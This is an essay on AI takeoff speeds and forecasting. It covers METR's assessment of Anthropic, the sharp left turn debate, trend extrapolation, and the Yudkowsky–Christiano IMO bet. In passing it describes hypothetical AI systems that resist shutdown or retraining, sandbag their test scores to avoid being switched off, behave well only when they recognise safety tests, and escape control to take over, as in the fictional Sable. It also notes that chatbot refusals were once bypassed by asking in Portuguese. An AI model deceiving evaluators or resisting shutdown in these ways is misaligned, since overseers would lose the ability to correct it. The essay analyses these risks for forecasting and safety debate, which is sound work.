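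Reinforcement learning could also have produced a temporary gain. OpenAI's first reasoning models caused most of the bend in the frontier trend in 2024, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit a year later. If so, Anthropic's speed-up would fade once it had caught up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted that growth in time horizons across the whole field would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. It put growth at the time at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

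This would explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since those developers would have sped up earlier. But if the AECI and Epoch's index use similar scales, Anthropic was not behind to begin with, because its old slope of about 15 points a year matched the frontier's. One of its models also now holds the record on Epoch's index, so Anthropic has done more than catch up.

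The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but doubts that the effect compounds. Naam (2026) calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Roughly speaking, if the loop has a fifth of the strength it needs, each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, and all the follow-on gains together add only 25% to the first. He argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down.

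Naam published this before METR's assessment, but a doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't refute him, because AI can make researchers twice as productive without making the next doubling any easier. His evidence also comes mostly from OpenAI and Google. He says he used little from Anthropic because it had not published data as detailed.

### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest test is to wait for more scores. If Anthropic's index goes back to rising about 15 points a year, the extra gain was temporary. If it keeps rising by near 29, the pace has changed but isn't compounding. If it speeds up again, Forethought's loop becomes much more plausible. With error margins of several points, telling these outcomes apart may take a year or more, which is a long time if the loop is real.

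Data on training efficiency could give an answer sooner. If AI is making researchers more productive in general, the compute Anthropic needs to reach a given level of performance should be falling faster than before in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. If Anthropic is just catching up on reinforcement learning, pre-training should show no such speedup. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published its pre-training loss and asked other companies to do the same, as a way to track the pace of progress. Anthropic's data would help show which kind of training sped up.

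Comparing companies would also help. OpenAI also uses AI agents heavily in its research, yet its internal index has risen by only 16.4 points a year. That index may not use the same scale as Anthropic's. If it does, Anthropic either gets far more out of its AI than OpenAI does or has some other advantage it hasn't disclosed.

A developer could also randomly assign some research teams to use only last year's model for a month, then compare how much compute the two groups' new methods save. This experiment would measure AI's effect on research directly, instead of inferring it from a bend in a graph, but it would slow down the teams with the older model.

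### Models the public hasn't seen

The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models from METR's report. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. According to Rodriguez, all three score higher than any model Anthropic had released by then.

If a company always waits the same time before releasing a model, the public curve is the internal curve shifted later, but a changing delay also changes the curve's shape. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 29 points a year, and over that year its delay grows from one month to four. The public sees only nine months of progress, or about 22 points, and may conclude that AI is slowing down. If the company then releases its newest model at once, the public sees a jump of about 10 points.

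A faster pace also means that the same delay hides more progress. A four-month delay hid about 5 points at Anthropic's old rate and hides about 10 at the new one. The gap isn't always that large. According to dprkay, two of the internal versions on METR's graph scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress.

Scores may understate the gap in what companies can do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, points out that AI companies can also get more out of the same model than ordinary customers can, by running it with vastly more compute.

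The feedback loop also runs on the internal models, because Anthropic's researchers use them. A precursor of a dangerous ability could therefore appear and help build its successor before anyone outside the company can test for it. Forethought concluded that governments would need to monitor companies' research progress and the most powerful systems they use internally. METR could do this at Anthropic only at the company's invitation and on its terms. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR's access ended on 29 October, within weeks of the end of Model 4's training.

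## Does past smoothness count against a sudden jump in the future?

Frontier scores have mostly risen smoothly, although the slope has changed, and many people take this as evidence that no sudden jump is coming. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of jump. If a jump could come at any time, every smooth year makes it less likely. But some people expect smooth progress until AI reaches a certain level or somebody invents a different way to build it, and a jump only then. The record fits their view as well as it fits their opponents'.

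### Soares's sharp left turn

The best-known forecast of this kind is the sharp left turn. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), reasons roughly as follows:

1. Many kinds of training teach an AI the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons have a simple logical structure behind them, as arithmetic is behind every correct sum, so an AI will tend to learn them if developers push its training far enough.

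2. At some point, an AI learns them well enough to master fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It probably won't need special training for its most skilled feats, just as people reached the Moon without first evolving to be rocket engineers.

3. Nothing similar pulls the AI towards the goals its developers intended, because the same general skills work for almost any goal.

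4. A highly capable AI has reasons to get around the restrictions its developers trained into it. For example, it can't achieve most goals if somebody switches it off.

5. Safety training that worked on the weaker AI therefore fails at about the time the AI becomes dangerous.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove it from the game, and not to strip-mine the landscape. It also gives the right answers to moral questions, so the staff conclude that alignment is easy. When its abilities generalise, it still judges bad situations realistically in new settings, but it is no longer willing to let people shut it down.

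This scenario doesn't require AI to speed up AI research. Soares points out that humans far surpass other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. His concern is intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees don't. He says he is summarising his view that such a turn will come rather than arguing for it in full.

A single missing ability could hold an AI back in many fields at once, just as it can in a cyberattack. If an AI were good at planning, programming and biology but forgot everything between sessions, giving it a lasting memory might suddenly let it run projects that take months.

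Researchers have since split the scenario into three main claims and two optional ones. Only some of them are about speed:

| Claim | What it concerns | Does a smooth capability curve count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalise to many fields without special training | How far abilities reach | No |
| Optional: this happens in all fields at the same time | Whether fields improve together | Only if the curve shows fields improving at different times |
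| Optional: this happens in a sudden jump | Speed | Yes |
| Alignment methods that used to work stop working | Alignment | No |
| People fail to intervene | Speed, if they notice too late; otherwise whether they can find a fix | Only if speed is the reason |

Someone can therefore reject the sudden jump and still accept the rest of the argument. For example, an AI could become an expert in biology, then hacking, then persuasion over three years, with its scores rising steadily. In the second year, it could learn to recognise safety tests and behave well only during them. Its capability curve would still be smooth, although its alignment had failed.

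A good record on alignment tests wouldn't reassure Soares either. He expects AI systems to get better at such tests before the turn and thinks this will create a false sense of security. He argues by analogy that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but an enhanced chimpanzee would be no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) expects alignment methods to keep working as models become more capable. He lists eight alignment methods, including training on human ratings of a model's answers, and eleven advances in capability, such as the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. He doesn't expect any of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the methods, across all 88 pairs. This is good evidence about improvements of that size,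 but these advances mostly make the same kind of model more efficient or better, and Soares is worried about a much larger change.

### What six smooth years are worth

Suppose that in early 2020, when OpenAI published its scaling law, somebody gives equal odds to the view that progress will always be smooth and the view that there is a 10% chance of a large jump each year. If the second view is right, the chance of six years without a jump is 0.9⁶, or 53%.

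Now picture 1,000 possible worlds, with 500 for each view. After six years, all 500 of the always-smooth worlds are still smooth, but only about 266 of the others are. If our world has been smooth so far, the probability that it is one with a yearly risk of a jump is

$$\frac{266}{500+266} \approx 35\%$$

So six smooth years lower the probability from 50% to 35%. (This counts the speed-up of 2024 as smooth, because the jump at its start was far smaller than the one Soares has in mind.) The result depends on what the person expected:

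| When a jump was supposed to come | Chance of six smooth years | Probability of this view afterwards (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance every year | 12% | 11% |
| 10% chance every year | 53% | 35% |
| 2% chance every year | 89% | 47% |
| Only beyond a level AI has not reached | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, smooth years don't favor always-smooth progress over a later jump. Suppose someone starts out thinking three views are equally likely: progress is always smooth, there is a 10% risk of a jump each year, or a jump will happen once AI passes some level it hasn't yet reached. Six smooth years would raise the probability of both the first and third views from 33% to about 40%.

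Soares expects a sudden jump once AI passes some level of capability. He doesn't say that a jump was likely in 2021 or 2023, so smooth progress in those years is no evidence against his view. He acknowledges that this is awkward, because people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He can't specify those levels and only hopes to recognise them.

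If nobody knows the level of AI progress at which a jump would come, smooth progress makes a jump less likely overall, but it can also make one slightly more likely in the near future. The size of these effects depends on how far AI has advanced, not on how many years have passed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a jump will come during the next ten tenfold increases in compute, and that it is equally likely to come during any of them. If compute grows fourfold a year, three tenfold increases take about five years. If they pass without a jump, the probability that one will come during the remaining seven is 41%, down from 50% for the original ten. But the chance that it comes during the next tenfold increase rises from 5% to about 6%, because there are fewer increases left in which it could happen.

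Supporters of this view can also avoid being proved wrong by raising the capability level at which they expect a sudden jump each time AI passes it. Anyone who predicted in 2020 that the jump would come once AI could write working programs was wrong, but they could now say only that it will come at "real" general intelligence, and that prediction can't fail until such intelligence arrives. The view is more useful if its supporters name the level beforehand.

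Past smoothness isn't evidence for or against a jump that would happen only beyond a level AI hasn't yet reached. People need other reasons to believe in such a jump or reject it, and the two main ones are an analogy with human evolution and the possibility of a new method.

### Did humans make a sharp left turn?

According to Soares, evolution is the only real example we have of a process producing intelligence, and it produced a sharp change. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but humans used machines to overtake every other animal on measures such as flying speed, altitude and carrying capacity. Someone who plotted those measures for animals over millions of years would not have predicted this.

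Christiano's answer is that natural selection wasn't favouring the ability to design technology, do science or accumulate culture, because these have little to do with what a chimpanzee must do to survive. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes this argument at length and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument". There may therefore have been simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities in chimpanzees, but that natural selection didn't favour until late. Similarly, if farmers have always bred cows for milk, a few generations of breeding for speed might make them much faster. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so they should find the simple changes early.

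The argument assumes that such simple changes were available to chimpanzees, which is hard to check, and that AI developers find simple, powerful changes soon after they become possible. Reasoning models may be a counterexample to the second assumption. Companies spent years trying to make their chatbots more useful before they trained them to reason at length, which raised scores abruptly. But the same training might not have worked on much weaker models, in which case developers may not have been late.

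AI Impacts makes a similar objection. Natural selection favoured, roughly, the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, and by that measure it is unclear that early humans were far ahead of other hominids. So it should be possible to build an agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain that does what humans do, only somewhat worse. The group also doubts that individual intelligence explains human success, because language lets people pool what they know. It would take the analogy more seriously if individual humans proved radically better than apes at some mental ability that natural selection had been favouring, even indirectly.

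Pope accepts that humans made a sharp left turn but attributes it to an obstacle that AI doesn't face. An animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it learns is lost when it dies. Humans got around this by teaching their children.

Pope roughly estimates that if a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. He thinks brains improved gradually all along, but the improvement mattered so much only once people could build on what earlier generations had learned.

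AI developers waste far less learning than that. They train most new models from scratch, but each uses far more compute than the one before. If every model uses four times the compute of its predecessor, all the earlier models together used only a third as much as the latest one. Even reusing all their training perfectly would be like increasing the next model's compute by a third, which is far less than a 100,000-fold increase.

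Pope still thinks takeoff could be fast, either because AI systems speed up AI research or because they collect their own training data in fields such as biology. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and researchers can already experiment with early versions of each.

Soares also uses evolution to argue that alignment won't generalise. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, yet their human descendants invented condoms. Pope replies that each person's brain learns from scratch, so people who grow up with supermarkets and birth control learn to want different things than ancient humans did. He therefore compares ancient and modern humans to two separately trained models, not to one model that behaves differently after its release. A smooth capability curve doesn't help settle this dispute, which is about goals.

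Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that his standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since the exact mechanism is rarely the same. That standard would also rule out the history of bridges and explosives as evidence that AI will progress smoothly. Pope's account also doesn't explain why human culture kept growing when the culture of other animals didn't, even though they too pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to crack nuts by watching adults.

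In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns as brains do, says he thinks progress in knowledge requires people to generate and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on those. In his view, Pope explains how humans share ideas but leaves out how they select and accumulate them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody has given them new data or told them which ideas were right.

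Byrnes thought that the public AI models of the time could generate ideas but not select and accumulate them to any significant degree. A person can permanently drop a belief they realise is wrong, whereas a model that identifies a mistake in one conversation will usually start the next with the same parameters. If AI gains the ability to select and accumulate ideas, Byrnes expects it to go far beyond existing human knowledge, as humans went beyond chimpanzees. It might do so faster than humans did, because its training text already contains what people took thousands of years to work out.

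Recent progress in mathematics doesn't show whether AI is close to this, because a computer can check a formal proof. Byrnes is more concerned with fields such as law, military strategy and running a business, where nothing can immediately confirm that an idea is good.

The evolution analogy shows that a jump is possible, since humans pulled far ahead of related species in a short time. It is much weaker evidence that AI will do the same, because there has been only one such case and researchers disagree about what caused it.

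### A new method with its own curve

A scaling law describes one kind of model, trained in one way on one kind of data. Kaplan's team found that LSTMs, an older type of neural network, followed a different curve from transformers, the design behind today's language models. If somebody invents a very different method, the curve for language models may be little help in predicting how well it will work.

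In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes bases his forecast on this possibility. He doesn't believe language models will ever reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects it to come from a method that learns more like the human brain, and he considers today's scaling curves irrelevant to that method.

Byrnes cites the brain as evidence that such a method exists. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome, yet the same design let people invent farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain. Nobody has worked out how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does this, so Byrnes thinks an important learning method is still undiscovered.

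His numbers are far from the current trend:

| | *Foom & Doom 1* |
|---|---|
| Hardware to train an AI of human level | About one consumer graphics card |
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for that step | 0 to 2 years |
| When superintelligence arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |

For comparison, he says *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, puts millions of person-years of research between those two levels. He doesn't rule out that a single training run could go from one to the other, perhaps within a week.

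On this view, weaker versions of the new method would exist, but hardly anyone would notice them. Language models can already do so much that a new method will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't. Byrnes thinks most of the difficult research will be over by then. He compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Building a program that could reach the level of a skilled human this way took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more.

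Smooth progress in language models until 2026 is no evidence against this forecast, since Byrnes didn't expect the new method before 2030. What language models can do is more relevant. He predicts that they will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help. If one did, that would undermine his main reason for expecting a new method to matter, even if the progress leading up to it had been smooth.

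Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions also applies to new methods, since somebody would probably have already found a simple method that worked much better. Byrnes admits that simple ideas are rarely discovered late in technologies that could make a lot of money, but he gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof could still turn out to be short.

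Critics of the essay think early versions of a brain-like method would be more useful than Byrnes expects. The first version would probably waste a lot of compute, so it would work well in a huge data centre long before anyone could run it on one graphics card. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would bring in its benefits gradually. And because evolution built the brain in small steps, they argue, each part must have been useful when it first appeared.

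That last point is weaker than it seems. Engineers developed the steam engine through a long series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. Similarly, researchers who copy the brain needn't discover its parts in the order in which they evolved.

The critics also interpret the record in Go differently. One estimate is that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from the level of a skilled player to far beyond that of the best human. If compute grew fourfold a year, that increase would take two and a half to four years. But a company that already had an enormous data centre for language models could provide the extra compute immediately.

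### Have new methods broken the trend before?

A large change in design doesn't have to cause a large change in performance. Nobody turned a horse-drawn carriage into a car by improving it a little at a time, but the first cars were not much faster than horses over long distances. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were a new design that brought an enormous jump in explosive power.

New methods often start out worse than old ones, which helps explain why they seldom cause a jump. Suppose the best existing systems get three times better each year, while a new method starts out a thousand times worse and gets ten times better each year. The new method catches up after almost six years. A chart of the best system in each year shows no effect from the new method until then, when the line becomes steeper, which is a trend break rather than a discontinuity. The new method would cause a jump only if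 it went from below the old systems to far above them between one release and the next, which is what Byrnes expects.

The history of language models mostly fits the gradual pattern. In one analysis of Epoch AI's data, the rate of progress less than doubled when transformers replaced LSTMs. Another comparison covered five designs, including GPT-3's and several newer alternatives to transformers. The compute they needed to reach the same loss varied by a factor of only about six, which is roughly 15 months of growth if compute quadruples each year. This range may understate how much designs can differ, because researchers rarely publish scaling curves for designs that do badly, and the comparison can't include designs that haven't been invented yet.

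Much of the progress has also come from small improvements that add up. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the training time by a factor of 15 with 21 changes, each of which made training about 14% faster on average. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, Byrnes replied that if language models have a long series of such improvements ahead, that is because they depend so heavily on data and compute. He doesn't expect the same of a brain-like method.

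The switch to reasoning models in 2024 disturbed the trend more, so changes of method can noticeably affect it. But the switch was still tiny compared with the change Byrnes expects, and reasoning models were language models with additional training, not a new kind of AI.

Investment in AI is also evidence about whether progress will be gradual. One critic of Byrnes's essay pointed out that a gradual takeoff predicts enormous investment before AI reaches human level, whereas the idea of a small team suddenly building superintelligence predicts nothing in particular about investment. Companies have invested enormous sums, and the critic thought this roughly doubled the odds of the gradual view relative to the sudden one. By that estimate, someone who had given the sudden view even odds should now give it 33%, while someone who had been 90% sure of it should still be 82% sure.

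The same critic estimated about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of one before AI is far beyond human ability. These are personal guesses, but the critic expects a fairly gradual takeoff and still thinks people working on AI safety somewhat underrate such jumps.

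## Can one extrapolate to an early date and still expect a sudden jump?

Many people expect very powerful AI soon because scores have been rising steadily and the line, if extended, reaches a worrying level within a few years. Anyone who argues this way but also expects a sudden jump can be accused of inconsistency. A line that reaches some level in 2030 passes through all the lower levels first, so a person who trusts it for the date should also expect AI to arrive gradually.

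Suppose the best models can do tasks that take a person 8 hours, and that this length doubles every four months. The trend then gives 16 hours after four months, 32 after eight, 64 after a year and 128 after sixteen months. A forecaster who uses this trend to predict 128 hours after sixteen months has also predicted 64 hours after a year. If they instead expect models to stay at 8 hours and then jump to 128, they are rejecting the trend and can't use it to justify the sixteen-month date.

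### Early or late, smooth or sudden

The date and the path are separate questions, which gives four combinations. Here "early" means within about ten years of the forecast:

| | Smooth | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | The scenario *AI 2027* | Yudkowsky, though he gives no date |
| **Late** | Christiano in 2022 | Byrnes, for the most part |

*AI 2027* extends recent progress until AI systems improve themselves, which makes its path very fast but still continuous. Christiano favoured a gradual takeoff and put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at only 25%. Byrnes expects a sudden arrival 5 to 25 years after 2025, a range that includes some early dates. Yudkowsky is the hardest to classify, because his remark that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car was partly about how slowly governments approve cars.

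When powerful AI arrives may still be related to how suddenly it arrives. Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has large effects sooner. Yudkowsky objected in their 2021 debate that this is true only relative to when superintelligence becomes possible, which people who expect a slow takeoff usually put later. Counting from 2021, those people expected large effects later than he did. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, agrees in *Not all short timelines are created equal* that a slower takeoff probably starts later.

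### What does a trend commit a forecaster to?

The charge of inconsistency mostly doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, because he doesn't get his dates from trends. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* rejected attempts to date AGI from the amount of computation done by brains or by evolution. He accepts that smooth trend lines may continue even as the world ends. But he said, in a comment reprinted in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that one could use those lines to predict sudden events only after watching it all happen "on a few other planets". Alexander adds that the trend gave a rough date, around 2027, for a particular score at predicting text, but no date for an AI that can invent superweapons.

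A forecaster who extrapolates a trend is also committed to gradual change only in what the graph measures. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about it, and when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. A person who knew that 200 was the important level could extrapolate to the right year and still expect sudden effects without contradiction. But everyone else could then watch the number approach 200, so the sudden change would not surprise them.

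Forecasters don't know the important level that precisely, but on a fast trend even a rough idea of it gives a fairly narrow range of dates. If the level is somewhere between 100 and 1,000 and the score triples every year, the date is uncertain by only about two years. A forecaster could therefore reasonably say that a sudden change is likely within a certain two-year period, without knowing which month's model will cause it.

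Cotra gives a more realistic example of how the same events can look smooth on one graph and sudden on another. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers, and asks how fast physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft then improves. On the fast-takeoff view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes. The improved AI then takes months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. Cotra notes that a graph of the AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout. A forecaster could extend that graph to 2028 and still expect people outside AI companies to see a sudden change.

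On the slow-takeoff view Cotra describes, AI must also automate the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on before the feedback loop starts. People would see physical signs of this before AI could fully replace scientists, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect AGI early and think it will change the physical world very slowly. They think AI might speed up research somewhat, or just keep it from slowing down. People can therefore agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about nearly everything that happens afterwards.

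Deception could also hide a smooth trend. Alexander describes an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. If it expects people to switch it off once they notice how capable it is, its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for a year. Its real abilities would rise smoothly, but its test scores would level off and people would be falsely reassured.

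### Adding the chance of a jump to a trend

A forecaster can also use a trend for one part of a forecast and a separate argument for the rest. Suppose the trend reaches a dangerous level at the end of year six, and each year there is also a 10% chance of a jump that reaches it at once. The chance that dangerous AI arrives within five years is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

This forecast is consistent, but the trend contributes nothing to the 41%. If progress simply followed the trend, the chance of arrival within five years would be zero. The whole figure comes from the assumed yearly chance of a jump, and it changes a lot with that assumption:

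| Yearly chance of a jump | Chance of arrival within five years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 67% |

The forecaster therefore needs another reason for the yearly figure, such as the analogy with human evolution or the possibility of a new method. Past smoothness is also evidence against a constant yearly risk. If six smooth years have lowered the probability that a 10% yearly risk exists from 50% to 35%, the chance of arrival within five years is about 14%, compared with 41% if the risk certainly exists.

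A smaller jump could bring the date forward without making the arrival sudden. If a jump at the end of year one equals two years of ordinary progress, AI reaches the dangerous level at the end of year four, after three more years of progress at the usual rate. People would have less time than they planned for, but they would still see the intermediate systems.

### How long will the trend last?

An early date based on a trend also requires the trend to continue. Sceptics often point out that exponential growth can't last forever and eventually flattens into an S-shape. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts this but gives examples of forecasters who expected the flattening too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that birth rates were about to level off in countries where they kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar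 power. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's chart and predicted a slowdown, but the next model beat their forecast.

Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often trends continue. He also mentions a trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which has stood since engineers reached the limits of one kind of engine and nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one. The examples are still a good reason not to predict a slowdown just because growth has lasted a long time.

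For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, which is the rule of thumb that a process will typically last about as long again as it already has. In the version that matches his figures, if a trend has lasted *t* years, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is

$$P = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so *t* is seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%. He argues that anyone who expects it to end sooner should explain what they know about AI progress that justifies this.

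The chance that the trend changes depends on when one dates its start. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in 2024. If the trend started then, it is about two and a half years old, and the rule implies about a 44% chance that it changes within two more years. The rule also doesn't distinguish between a slowdown and a speed-up, so someone who uses it to defend extrapolation should admit a substantial chance that progress accelerates. But an acceleration would be a trend break, and the rule gives no reason to expect a sudden jump.

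### The 2021 debate and the Olympiad bet

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find predictions for the next few years that would show which of them was right, but they had trouble finding any. Alexander explains that Christiano expected everything to grow steadily, while Yudkowsky expected the same until people suddenly died, so their views predicted the same things up to that point.

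Their main disagreement about mechanisms concerned AI that improves itself. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that small changes in a feedback loop can make an enormous difference, citing neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if each leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grow to about 22 billion if each leads to 1.001.

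Alexander doubted that the comparison works, because an AI's improvements don't disappear the way neutrons do. Any AI that can keep improving itself will eventually make substantial progress, but it's uncertain how long each step will take. He understood Christiano to mean that tools such as OpenAI's Codex, which helped researchers write programs, had already started this loop of self-improvement. But we can't tell from tools that help a little how fast the loop will run once AI does most of the research.

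Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed a world in which investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. Christiano expected fewer surprises in that world like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly surpassed earlier Go programs. He attributed such surprises to a lack of interest in AI, and thought more developers would have filled in the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that investors would spend that much, because he expected regulation to block profitable uses of AI.

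Yudkowsky named events he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as a single training run costing $10 trillion, or the economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid economic growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the world was close to ending, which made it hard to arrange a useful payout.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found only one clear bet, which concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in early 2022. Christiano gave a probability below 8% that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem, but about 20% on a bronze or silver medal.

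In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the company's model had worked under the same rules as the students, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). According to a comment on Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

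Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted them equally should therefore now put 67% on Yudkowsky and 33% on Christiano. If no AI had won gold, that person should have put only 52% on Christiano, because both had thought gold unlikely. The shift to 67% may be too big. Christiano accepted that neither of them had thought about the question carefully and that it would be reasonable not to update much. One commenter proposed a factor of 1.05 instead of two, which would move someone from 50% to 51%.

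The bet also provides little evidence about whether progress is continuous. Christiano wrote beforehand that automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had invested in it. A surprise in that field would be weak evidence about fields where many companies compete. Still, he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would take it as a sign that engineering effort matters more than the slow effect of scaling.

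The gold medal in 2025 was a small step beyond earlier results. Google's AlphaProof, a specialised formal-proof system, had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five problems solved in 2025 had difficulty ratings from 5 to 25, whereas AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which was rated 50. Epoch thought the main advance was in reliability, since the models wrote five complete proofs with only one submission allowed. Gold came earlier than Christiano had thought likely, but that isn't evidence that he was wrong to expect gradual progress.

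### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier accused them of something close to the inconsistency above. She argued that the most compelling reason to expect extraordinarily advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI already exists and keeps improving. But these systems have followed fairly predictable scaling laws, she wrote, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think studying them can teach us anything about superintelligence. She added that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it had spent plenty of time in between.

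A commenter answered that decades before today's AI existed, people already had good reason to expect superintelligence, because human brains prove that high intelligence is possible and machines could avoid some of the brain's limits. This argument supports the claim that superintelligence will come eventually, but not that it will come soon. Collier's objection therefore still applies to anyone who relies on recent progress to show that the danger is close.

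The philosopher William MacAskill also thinks that sudden leaps now look unlikely. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes, he accepts that AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years, but not within the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky had once considered. He argues that the book skips over this period, in which people could use each generation of AI to help align the next. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his best guess was that full automation of AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year. He gave a much larger intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance.

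MacAskill's forecast is gradual but not slow. Max Harms makes a similar point in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, noting that *AI 2027* extrapolated a predictable trend and still arrived at an intelligence explosion. He also denies that the book's argument needs a fast takeoff, partly because he thinks even gradual progress leaves only one attempt at aligning an AI that could take over the world.

Collier conceded in her answer to Harms that she had overstated her case when she wrote that everything in the book depends on a runaway intelligence explosion. She still thought the book's conclusion required a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. As evidence, she cited the book's fictional AI, Sable, which thinks for sixteen hours overnight, works out how to escape its developer's control, and takes over the world within months.

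Another commenter replied that earlier models in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that Sable differs from them in degree because of three technical advances that arrive together. He argued that real models had also combined several large advances in one generation, although he expected reality to be somewhat more continuous than the story. Collier asked why lessons from current models wouldn't help to contain Sable if its behaviour is only a stronger form of theirs.

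The book's defenders answer that such lessons often fail to carry over even without a jump. For example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied that developers have also fixed many problems with existing models. These failures and fixes all come from systems far too weak to take over the world, so they don't show which safeguards would work on a system that could.

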